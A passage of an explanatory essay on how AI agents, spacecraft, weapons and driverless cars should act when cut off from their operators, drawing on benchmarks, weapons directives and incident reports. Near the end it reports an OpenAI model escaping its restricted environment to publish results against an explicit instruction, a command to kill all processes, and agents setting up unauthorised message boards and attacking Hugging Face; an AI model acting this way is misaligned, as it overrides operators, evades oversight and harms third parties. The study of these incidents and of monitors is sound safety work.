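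If contact is brief, the agent may have to infer the goal from a single action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes an "inference ceiling" on what an agent can learn from one action and proposes a way past it. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places one.

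Suppose the person wants A, but the robot initially gives A a probability of only 20 per cent. The person places a block at the side. People who want A always do this, but so do half of those who want B, so the robot raises its estimate for A only to 33 per cent. Because it still rates B as more likely, it puts its block on top. If the person had started on top instead, the robot would have lowered its estimate for A. The person therefore cannot get A, and the same is true whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third.

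To fix this, the robot can assume that the person chooses an action with the robot's interpretation in mind. A block on top can only mean B, but a block at the side leaves a simple robot unsure, so a person who wants B does slightly better by starting on top. A robot that expects this treats a side placement as a signal for A and becomes certain of A, however unlikely it seemed before. The paper proves that this reasoning gives the best possible result if every goal has its own signal and sending the signal sacrifices nothing.

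The proof and the computed example involve no human participants, and real people might not send the signal. If the imagined simple robot misreads a side placement 34 per cent of the time, a person who wants B gains 0.44 points out of a possible 2 by starting on top. If it misreads only 3 per cent, the gain falls to 0.07, which a person could easily overlook. If someone who wanted B then carelessly placed a block at the side, the robot would become certain that they wanted A. The paper calls the robot corrigible because the person can steer it to either goal. This is a narrower meaning than accepting shutdown. One signal just before a link fails could settle the robot's goal for as long as the link is down, but once certain, the robot would have no reason to wait for further answers.

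### Language-model agents when nobody answers

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training of language models does little to encourage uncertainty about what a user wants, because raters score single responses and a model gains little by asking a question or hedging. *AgentHabit* (2026) distinguishes agents that ask and wait, ask while proceeding, state their assumptions and proceed, proceed on unstated assumptions, or silently leave out part of the work. When the operator is out of contact, an agent that asks and waits may get nothing done, while one that states its assumptions at least leaves a record for the operator's return. Such a record is not always enough. *AgentAbstain* (2026) scores an agent as failing to hold back if it takes a consequential action and adds a warning afterwards.

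In the closest experiment to a contact gap, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), nobody replied if an agent asked a question. The researchers adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each. One version had complete instructions. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, each with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and operates its tools), and made three attempts at each combination, for a total of 20,160 runs.

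A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and respected the intended constraints, including any that the instructions left out:

| Instructions | Finished | Respected constraints | Succeeded | Estimated gain if questions were answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | +6.6 points |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | +24.1 points |
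| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | +6.6 points |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | +9.6 points |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | +3.1 points |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | +3.2 points |

Agents that lacked a goal mostly failed to finish but seldom broke a rule, while agents that weren't told about a constraint finished as often as usual and nearly always broke it. The zero in the last row is a harsh score, since an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has told it, and the designers had supplied tools that would violate it. But operators do forget to state rules, as with the wetland in the earlier pump example. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because the agents had some indication of the limits. They still broke them in more than half of the runs.

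The last column also indicates when agents asked questions. To estimate the gain from asking, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. The size of the gain implies that agents asked in roughly 30 per cent of runs with a missing goal but only about 4 per cent of runs with missing constraints, assuming that the tasks that prompted questions were of average difficulty. Agents therefore asked far more often when the omission stopped them from working than when it allowed them to do something the operator would forbid. The estimated gain is optimistic because it assumes that each question would have brought all the missing information.

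How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked questions in 26.6 per cent of runs with the NullClaw harness, compared with between 8.5 and 10.7 per cent with the other three. Designers may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks questions without retraining its model.

Results also varied between attempts. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average success of the models tested. Across the six incomplete versions, agents using it succeeded at least once in three attempts 39.9 per cent of the time, but in all three only 11 per cent of the time. An agent working unattended usually has one attempt, so an operator could not rely on a successful trial run. The five-minute limit was also too short to show whether an agent that starts by waiting would eventually guess.

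### What an answer adds

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured the effect of answers directly. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete tasks, and compared agents that had nobody to ask with agents that could question a simulated user. The user was another language model, which knew the original instructions and answered questions about whatever was missing. For the 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, the share in which at least one of three attempts succeeded was:

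| Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete, nobody to ask | Incomplete, user answers | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Three models had perfect scores because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that these three could solve. Newer versions of all five models have since been released, so the exact figures are dated. Receiving answers to their questions restored roughly half or more of the agents' lost success, but no agent returned to its original level. A language model reviewing the questions often found fault with them, most commonly because an agent had combined several questions into one.

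Users' answers mattered less for repairing software. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 79 per cent of the incomplete tasks both with and without a user, and asked questions in only 11 per cent of attempts. The existing code may have supplied some of the missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69 per cent without a user to 91 per cent with one. An agent that can find missing information in its environment is less affected by its operator's absence. However, Sonnet's result suggests that agents miss useful opportunities to ask.

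Pu and colleagues then varied what Sonnet 4.5 knew about the user's availability. When they told it that the user was sitting with it and waiting for questions, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts and completed 64.9 per cent of the intermediate goals. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and completed 56 per cent. This matches the theoretical prediction that an agent asks less when it loses more by waiting. But the first prompt also included an instruction not to guess, and the second included an instruction to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. Sonnet 4.5 may have been following these instructions instead of weighing the value of an answer.

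Pu and colleagues observed that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led to a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could make the omission easier to notice. This fits the estimates by Huang and colleagues, in which asking questions helped much more when a goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. Before a period without contact, an operator may therefore do better to tell the agent that a detail is undecided than to describe it vaguely.

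Working out an unclear request is difficult even when the user is available to talk. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, found that language models identified the user's intended task 22 to 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 48 per cent for people in the same setting. Further training improved the models, but not to the human level.

Simulated users may make asking questions look more useful than it is in practice, because they reply at once and know exactly what information is missing. In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), 12 people used an agent that sent them messages about their daily plans. They left its last message unanswered in 109 of 336 conversations, and 10 of the 12 failed to answer some of its questions fully. Agents in *LHAW* had either no user or one who always replied, and those in *AM-Bench* never got a reply. Neither experiment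 tested late or intermittent replies, which an agent would face with a distant or overloaded operator.

### Whether confidence tracks mistakes about intent

An agent that cannot ask would benefit from knowing how likely it is to have misunderstood its instructions. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report two numbers at each step. Action confidence is how sure the agent is that its next action will help, given its understanding of the task. Request uncertainty runs from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one missing critical details. If request uncertainty reaches a set threshold, the system asks the user instead of acting. For example, a request for "a shirt" with no size or colour should produce high request uncertainty, while a complete request with many similar products to choose from should lower only action confidence.

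Matsnev tested the method with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete, and scored the agents by F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most incomplete tasks and seldom about complete ones. On the household tasks, agents using the method scored 73 per cent higher on average than agents that reported a single confidence figure, and 36 per cent higher than agents that also tracked that figure from step to step. On the shopping tasks, the method scored highest with every model.

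Matsnev's results are evidence that language models can separate an unclear request from a difficult task when a prompt tells them to. They do not show that the models' stated doubts are calibrated to how often they misread the user, because Matsnev measured whether agents noticed a missing detail, not how likely their best guess was to be right. Researchers seem not to have tested this calibration directly.

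*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence in their answers to factual multiple-choice questions was largely independent of whether the answers were correct. Models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, this change raised confidence from close to zero to as high as 60 per cent. An agent might similarly overrate its own reading of an instruction, although interpreting a person's wishes differs from answering a factual question. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that stated confidence may reflect a learned way of speaking rather than internal uncertainty.

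The same doubt applies to questions. A model may ask because its prompt encourages it to, or because training rewarded asking, without having anything like a probability distribution over objectives. GPT-5.2 is a likely example in the *LHAW* results. It asked questions in 97 per cent of attempts on MCP-Atlas, and the reviewing model judged that 38 per cent of its attempts with questions asked for too much. The absence of a question is equally hard to interpret, since *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Stronger evidence of uncertainty about objectives would be an agent that asks more when the possible objectives call for different actions, and less when one action suits them all. Other researchers have tested whether language models accept shutdown, but a model could accept it without being uncertain about its objective.

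### Choosing when to step in

A supervisor can still stop an agent that does not ask, but when no person is available, the supervisor may have to be another AI model. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well models do this job. Small language models acted as workers in the simulated back office of an online shop, handling refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A supervising model watched a recorded run and decided, before each irreversible action such as a refund or an email, whether to let it proceed. It could replace only one action per run and did not know whether the worker would succeed.

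Canale and Soulis used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. After an intervention, they restored the simulation to that moment, carried out the replacement action and let the worker continue five times. They also continued five times from the worker's original action, to measure how often it would have recovered anyway. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the intervention:

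| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs | Failing runs interrupted | Successful runs interrupted | Average output per decision (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 points | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 points | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 points | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 points | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 1,766 |
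| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 points | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 1,008 |

All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run and left most of the successful ones alone, so they were good at recognising trouble. They were worse at choosing when to intervene and what to do, and many runs still failed even with the best supervisor. Interrupting a successful run did little damage because the worker usually completed the task anyway. That may not hold where the interruption is itself dangerous, such as stopping a car in the fast lane.

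The experiment was easier than live supervision in some respects. The simulation paused while the supervisor deliberated, and runs averaged 17 decisions. The two best supervisors wrote the most before each decision, so part of their advantage might disappear if the worker could not wait. The workers made honest mistakes and did not try to avoid detection. Each task had a definite correct result, so the supervisors had to spot errors in carrying out a known objective, not errors about what the operator wanted.

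Canale and Soulis also gave four of these models the complete record of each failed run, told them that it had failed, and asked for one correction. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. The other three models showed no significant difference. A model's skill at explaining past failures may therefore be a poor predictor of its skill at preventing new ones.

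Sol made its live interventions earlier in the run than the other supervisors did, and 81 per cent of Sol's interventions made the worker read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action. The worker still made the later decision, and could repeat its original mistake after Sol had used its only intervention.

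## Spacecraft, weapons and driverless cars

When Canale and Soulis tested their supervisors, the simulated shop paused until the supervisor decided. A spacecraft, weapon or car keeps moving while its operator decides, so its designers must choose in advance what it does in the meantime. The record of these machines is evidence about the conditions an uncertain agent would meet during a contact gap, such as how long answers take and which default actions turn out to be safe. It is not evidence of whether objective uncertainty makes an agent defer, because the machines follow goals and rules that people fixed in advance, and few if any infer people's preferences as an agent in an assistance game would.

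### Stopping and waiting for Earth

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so distance alone imposes a minimum delay:

| Distance from Earth | One way | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes |
| Jupiter | 33 to 54 minutes | 1.1 to 1.8 hours |
| Alpha Centauri | 4.37 years | 8.7 years |

A Mars rover moving at 4 centimetres a second would cover between 15 and 110 metres while a signal about an obstacle travelled to Earth and the reply came back. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes the usual solution, which is essentially to stop and wait for orders from mission control when faced with anything new. A probe may put itself into safe mode after a navigation failure or another fault, and a rover will halt in front of an unexpected obstacle or back away from it.

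Waiting suits these missions because delay usually does little harm. The rock in front of the rover will not move, and an answer is almost certain to come. But if the craft's receiver has failed, no order will get through, and a craft that only waits is lost. Designers can set a time limit after which the craft tries another radio or antenna.

Spacecraft can need some independence even close to Earth, where the signal delay is tiny. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, points to the Starlink satellites, which rely increasingly on automated collision avoidance in crowded orbits, and to the Falcon 9 booster, which steers itself to a precise landing. The difficulty is probably the number of satellites for Starlink and the speed of the descent for the booster. Wang argues that for many future missions, rigid pre-programmed behaviour will be as inadequate as purely manual control. If that is right, a single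 rule such as "stop and wait" will not be enough.

### When stopping would lose the mission

A spacecraft arriving at a planet usually has to fire its engine to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If the engine stops too early, the craft may fly past and never return. Suppose the planet is 50 light-minutes from Earth and the engine must fire for 30 minutes. The burn will end 20 minutes before the controllers receive the signal that it has begun, so they cannot help with a fault that appears halfway through.

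The craft's fault protection, the software that detects faults and responds to them, must then choose between shutting the engine down and carrying on. The right choice depends on what each error would lose. In the following invented figures, the mission is worth 100, stopping always prevents the damage from a real fault, and carrying on after a false alarm does no harm:

| Situation | Loss from stopping | Loss from carrying on with a real fault | Stop if the chance of a real fault is |
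|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising between planets | 1 | 100 | above 1% |
| Braking, with a second chance later | 40 | 100 | above 40% |
| Braking, with no second chance | 100 | 100 | never high enough |
| Braking, no second chance, and a crash could contaminate a moon | 100 | 1,000 | above 10% |

An alarm that is right 5 per cent of the time should therefore put a cruising craft into safe mode, but should not interrupt any of the braking manoeuvres. Designers can program the fault protection to keep the engine running during orbit insertion, but the craft must then reliably identify which stage of the mission it is in. If its clock is wrong, it may apply the cruising rule during the manoeuvre, enter safe mode and lose the mission.

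In the first three situations, the craft can have exactly the same objective as its controllers. The uncertainty is about whether the fault is real, and more uncertainty about human preferences would not improve the decision. The last situation is different because someone has to decide how bad contaminating a moon would be. If the controllers put that loss at 10,000 instead of 1,000, the craft should stop when the chance of a real fault exceeds 1 per cent. They have to make this judgement before the manoeuvre because the craft cannot query them during it.

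### Probes too far away to ask

Hein and Baxter argue that a probe at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun, could not wait for orders. On the way there, its AI would have to correct course, maintain the craft and deal with faults. It would then approach a pair of stars from outside the plane of their orbits, which would require a complicated orbit insertion. It would also have to release smaller probes and rank their competing needs.

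A probe travelling at a constant tenth of the speed of light could still send a question about eight years before its arrival and receive the reply as it reached the star. Hein and Baxter expect astronomers to have studied the main targets before launch, so the probe might well have useful questions that early. A reply about something it first noticed at close range would come too late, because at that speed the probe would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 83 minutes.

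The simplest of their designs, the Explorer, has a well-defined mission in a star system whose properties are already known. Its AI could combine a trained network that recognises interesting features with an algorithm that puts tasks in order. That algorithm would follow objective functions that designers hard-wired before launch and that stay fixed throughout the mission. Russell calls this approach the standard model. Any correction would take more than four years to reach the spacecraft.

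Hein and Baxter expect such a probe to cope badly with unfamiliar surroundings. They use a measure of intelligence that adds up how well an agent achieves its goals in different environments:

Π = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(μ, g)

Here ν is the weight of environment μ, γ is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is how well the agent achieves the goal there, from 0 to 1. The designers trained the probe for the solar system, and V is assumed to be close to zero wherever conditions differ enough from those there. If the probe scores 0.8 in familiar environments and zero elsewhere, and one environment in ten is familiar, Π is 0.08. As the destination becomes less like the solar system, Π approaches zero.

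The result follows from the assumption, which is probably too pessimistic, because a probe in strange surroundings could still do simple things such as keep its antenna pointed at Earth. Hein and Baxter also wrote before today's general-purpose models, which may adapt better. But giving the probe more abilities would not necessarily make it safer. In one of their examples, a probe builds a larger aperture for its telescope, which shifts its centre of mass, so it burns more fuel and has a shorter working life. Engineers on Earth might have noticed the problem if the probe had been able to consult them.

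A more ambitious design, the Philosopher, would plan its own research in unexplored surroundings while respecting principles such as planetary protection, the practice of not contaminating other worlds. This probe could be uncertain about its objective. For example, it might find a lake that may contain life. Its designers wanted both samples and an uncontaminated lake, but they may never have decided which mattered more.

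If the probe is in orbit, it can observe the lake from a distance and wait almost nine years for a ruling, which keeps both options open. The wait uses up much of its remaining life, but the probe has a reason to wait because contamination would be permanent. If it is flying past at a tenth of the speed of light, with the same uncertainty and signal delay, it must decide alone within hours whether to release a sampling craft or give up the samples.

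### Weapons that carry out an earlier decision

With weapons, an opponent may also cut the link on purpose. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. If operators can also intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, the system is operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, although it may track and home in on them by itself.

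A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact is still pursuing a target chosen by a human, while an autonomous one continues to choose targets itself. Both kinds already operate without a link to their operators. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the V2U, a Russian munition that circles while searching for a target and can reportedly complete an attack without operator control. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, by contrast, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal.

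It can be hard for an observer who sees a strike to tell whether the weapon or a human operator selected the target. A 2021 United Nations report discussed the possible use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, to attack convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full.

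Users may also allow a weapon to do less than it can. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly complete a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites, the operator still decides whether to attack. If the link failed under that arrangement, the drone would still be technically able to strike but would not have permission.

### Rules for lost contact

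Directive 3000.09 requires tests that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish its engagement within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot do so, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon without a communications link cannot obtain that input, so by implication it must end the engagement. Because the commander sets the limits in advance, the weapon can apply them without contact, using a clock and a reliable estimate of its position.

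Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the 2023 version added a limit on area, while the previous version limited only duration. He also points out that measures must now "provide sufficient confidence" rather than "ensure", which is a softer requirement.

The Department of Defense's 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that, if communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The 2023 text has no separate rule for lost communications. It includes "communications degradation" in a list of possible causes of failure, which Human Rights Watch (2023) found the department had carried over from 2012.

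The old rule partly survives in how the directive classifies weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from a special review by senior officials only if it has no intended autonomous mode. If designers want a drone to start choosing its own targets once its link fails, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and three again before it enters service, unless another exemption applies. The practical difference may be small, but the 2012 clause stated directly what the weapon must not do when contact failed, whereas designers must now infer this from several provisions.

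The directive does not require weapons to get fresh permission each time they fire, although that would avoid many mistakes. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the aims of the mission, and this expressly does not mean that weapons should never engage. Commanders have a further reason to reject such a requirement, because an enemy with a radio jammer could stop every weapon that stops when it loses contact. The earlier extension of the off-switch game assumed that links fail for reasons unrelated to the action. That assumption is false under jamming, because the enemy will cut the link exactly when the weapon is about to be useful.

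The need for speed also pushes militaries toward autonomy. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are too urgent or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. These weapons may select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles, and operators must be able to intervene. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, goes further. It describes AI starting actions while humans monitor it, and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

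Even an operator's clear decision can become outdated before the weapon carries it out. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At 40 kilometres an hour, a tank could have travelled 13 kilometres in those 20 minutes, so the original tanks may be anywhere in an area of about 560 square kilometres, perhaps among other vehicles that nobody approved as targets.

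According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one. The directive's glossary states that a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group, so the swarm may not attack just any tank it finds. It remains unclear whether the swarm may pursue tanks it classifies as former members of the formation, and this depends on how reliably it can recognise them. A commander could settle the matter before launch by approving the attack only while the formation stays together, which would give the swarm a usable instruction for the most likely change in circumstances.

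These rules may already be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department in June to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. A Senate committee's draft law, described by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would require ways to intervene or end an attack and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. Neither would help much while a link is down. The draft would also require systems to keep records of how they selected their targets, which would help settle disputes like the one over the Kargu-2 and let operators find out what went wrong. It would set up a database of failures and near misses, which could include occasions when a default action worked. Liang is uncertain whether Congress will pass the draft.

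### Driverless cars that all ask at once

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when many agents need help at the same time. At its height it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and people filmed Waymo's driverless taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

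The cars had a suitable default for a dead traffic light. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. It occasionally requests confirmation that it is making the safest choice. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came so close together that they formed a backlog. Some answers arrived late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

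A standard model of queues shows why a system that works on ordinary days can fail so abruptly. Suppose one person answers requests, each takes a minute on average, and both the arrivals and the handling times vary at random:

| Requests per hour | Wait before someone starts on a request |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 minute on average |
| 54 | 9 minutes on average |
| 57 | 19 minutes on average |
| 120 | Keeps growing, and reaches about an hour after the first hour |

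Increasing requests from 54 to 57 an hour more than doubles the wait for everyone. A request may be worth a minute's delay to the car that sends it, but the car does not account for the delay it causes the others. Waymo has not published how often its cars requested help. If they had done so at one in twenty of their 7,000 crossings at dark signals, one person taking a minute per request would have needed nearly six hours to handle all 350.

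Stalled cars also create more work. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some of the taxis were blocking one another. A helper who treats each car separately may tell one to proceed when the car in front has to move first. If every two requests lead to one more because of blocked streets, the total doubles. If every request leads to at least one more, the number keeps growing until the cars stop or someone intervenes in the whole fleet.

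Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention the networks, so it is unclear whether some cars could not send their questions at all. Extra staff would shorten the queue but would not help a car without a signal.

In both cases, the event that made the cars unsure also reduced their chance of getting an answer. Designers who estimate that chance from ordinary days will overestimate it for the days when the cars most need help. A trial with one car would also miss the problem, because the helper would have no other cars to assist.

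Waymo's planned remedy is to give every car information about regional power cuts so that it can cross dark junctions "more decisively". One shared answer would replace thousands of similar questions. The plan resembles Plaut and colleagues' assumption that an answer given in one situation remains nearly right in similar ones. Cars that lose their connection after receiving the information could still use it.

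However, a shared answer can be wrong in many places at once. Waymo says police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car that treated the junction as a four-way stop might ignore an officer's signal. The cars would still need to recognise such exceptions and reserve their questions for those cases. Waymo calls the 7,000 crossings successful but does not separate those a person confirmed from those the car made alone, so the figure does not measure how safe the cars will be when they ask less often.

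### Choosing where to stop

A car that halts when in doubt may protect its passengers, but the effect on other people depends on how many cars do the same. Axios warns that hundreds of stationary taxis could block the streets during an earthquake, flood or fire. Designers who test the default on one car at a time will miss this problem. During the power cut, Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Pulling over was a better default than stopping in the road because it left room for emergency vehicles.

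After a collision, though, pulling over could be disastrous. A pedestrian may be trapped under the car, and even a slow move to the kerb would drag them along the road. If that harm counts as 10,000 and blocking the street counts as 5, the car should stay where it is whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 0.05 per cent. When a traffic signal has simply gone dark, the chance is far smaller, and the car should clear the road. After the car hits a person, the chance could easily be higher, and if its sensors cannot detect what is underneath, it should not move until someone has checked. The car must therefore recognise that it has hit a person, and there may be no remote operator free to tell it.

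## Software agents that work without live supervision

The operator of a software agent usually has a good connection to it and could stop it within seconds, but may not be watching. A programmer may start a coding agent and go to lunch, or a laboratory may run thousands of agents overnight, and the agents' actions take effect before anyone reads about them. Developers' data give some idea of how people supervise such agents. In one incident in 2026, the agents went unnoticed for more than a week.

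### Questions and interruptions in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with agents running on its Claude models. Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, its coding agent. A turn lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn is about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier, and then became somewhat shorter.

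Newer users let the agent carry out every action without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. A user who has switched off approvals can no longer veto an action, only stop the agent before the next one. That works well for code edits, which are easy to reverse, but badly for emails. The data don't measure how many experienced users were watching during the 91 per cent of turns they did not interrupt.

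Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than interruptions as tasks became harder. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. The most common reasons were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
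| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In 59 per cent of stops, the agent asked the user to choose, clarify or approve something, as would be expected of an agent unsure what the user wants. In another 33 per cent, it needed information or access, which an agent with a fixed goal would also need. Even the first group is weak evidence that the agent was uncertain about the user's objectives, because Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. The questions may reflect a trained habit rather than an estimate of the user's wishes.

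Logs of this kind don't show which questions an agent should have asked but didn't. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Claude also did the classifying. Someone could usually answer in these interactive sessions, so the figures are weak evidence of what the agent does when nobody replies. In the laboratory test where nobody replied, agents rarely asked about constraints missing from the instructions.

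Anthropic also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because Claude sometimes inferred human involvement where there was none. The share was lower for complex tasks (67 per cent), where mistakes are presumably harder to spot, than for very simple ones (87 per cent).

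About 8,000 of the sampled actions (0.8 per cent) appeared to be irreversible. If these were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one irreversible action, but they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as writing to customers.

### Agents that no longer gave up

Many earlier agents stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, a default that nobody seems to have designed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that often kept trying instead.

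In one test, a model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. It was instructed to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark's rules required participants to submit results to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's rules, spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, and published the results. When earlier models couldn't reach GitHub, they dropped that part of the task.

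An agent that treated both instructions as evidence of what its operator wanted should have seen clearly that it was to post only to Slack. The word "only" makes little sense unless the operator meant to rule out other places. Posting to Slack would also have let someone publish the results later, whereas publishing them could not be undone. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

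OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them. Retaining instructions matters for any agent that works while out of contact, because instructions given beforehand don't help if the agent loses track of them. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole series of actions, since each step may look acceptable by itself. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue.

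OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be minor. One miss was a command to end every process the agent had permission to end, which did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks.

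### The July attack on Hugging Face

The day after that post appeared, OpenAI (2026) announced that its agents were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had left its deployment safeguards off to measure what they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the chronology. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) adds an outside account of 7 to 13 July, based on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages.

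| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 4 to 8 July | Agents cause an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the affected service and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents carry out the main attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
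| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI therefore made the connection nine days after the main attack began and seven days after it subsided. Its staff could have stopped the tests at any time but did not know they needed to, a difficulty Wiener compared to ataxia. They began stopping the tests once they had investigated the alert. The people who handled the outage in early July did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. Warnings about hacking are also easy to dismiss when the tests themselves involve hacking.

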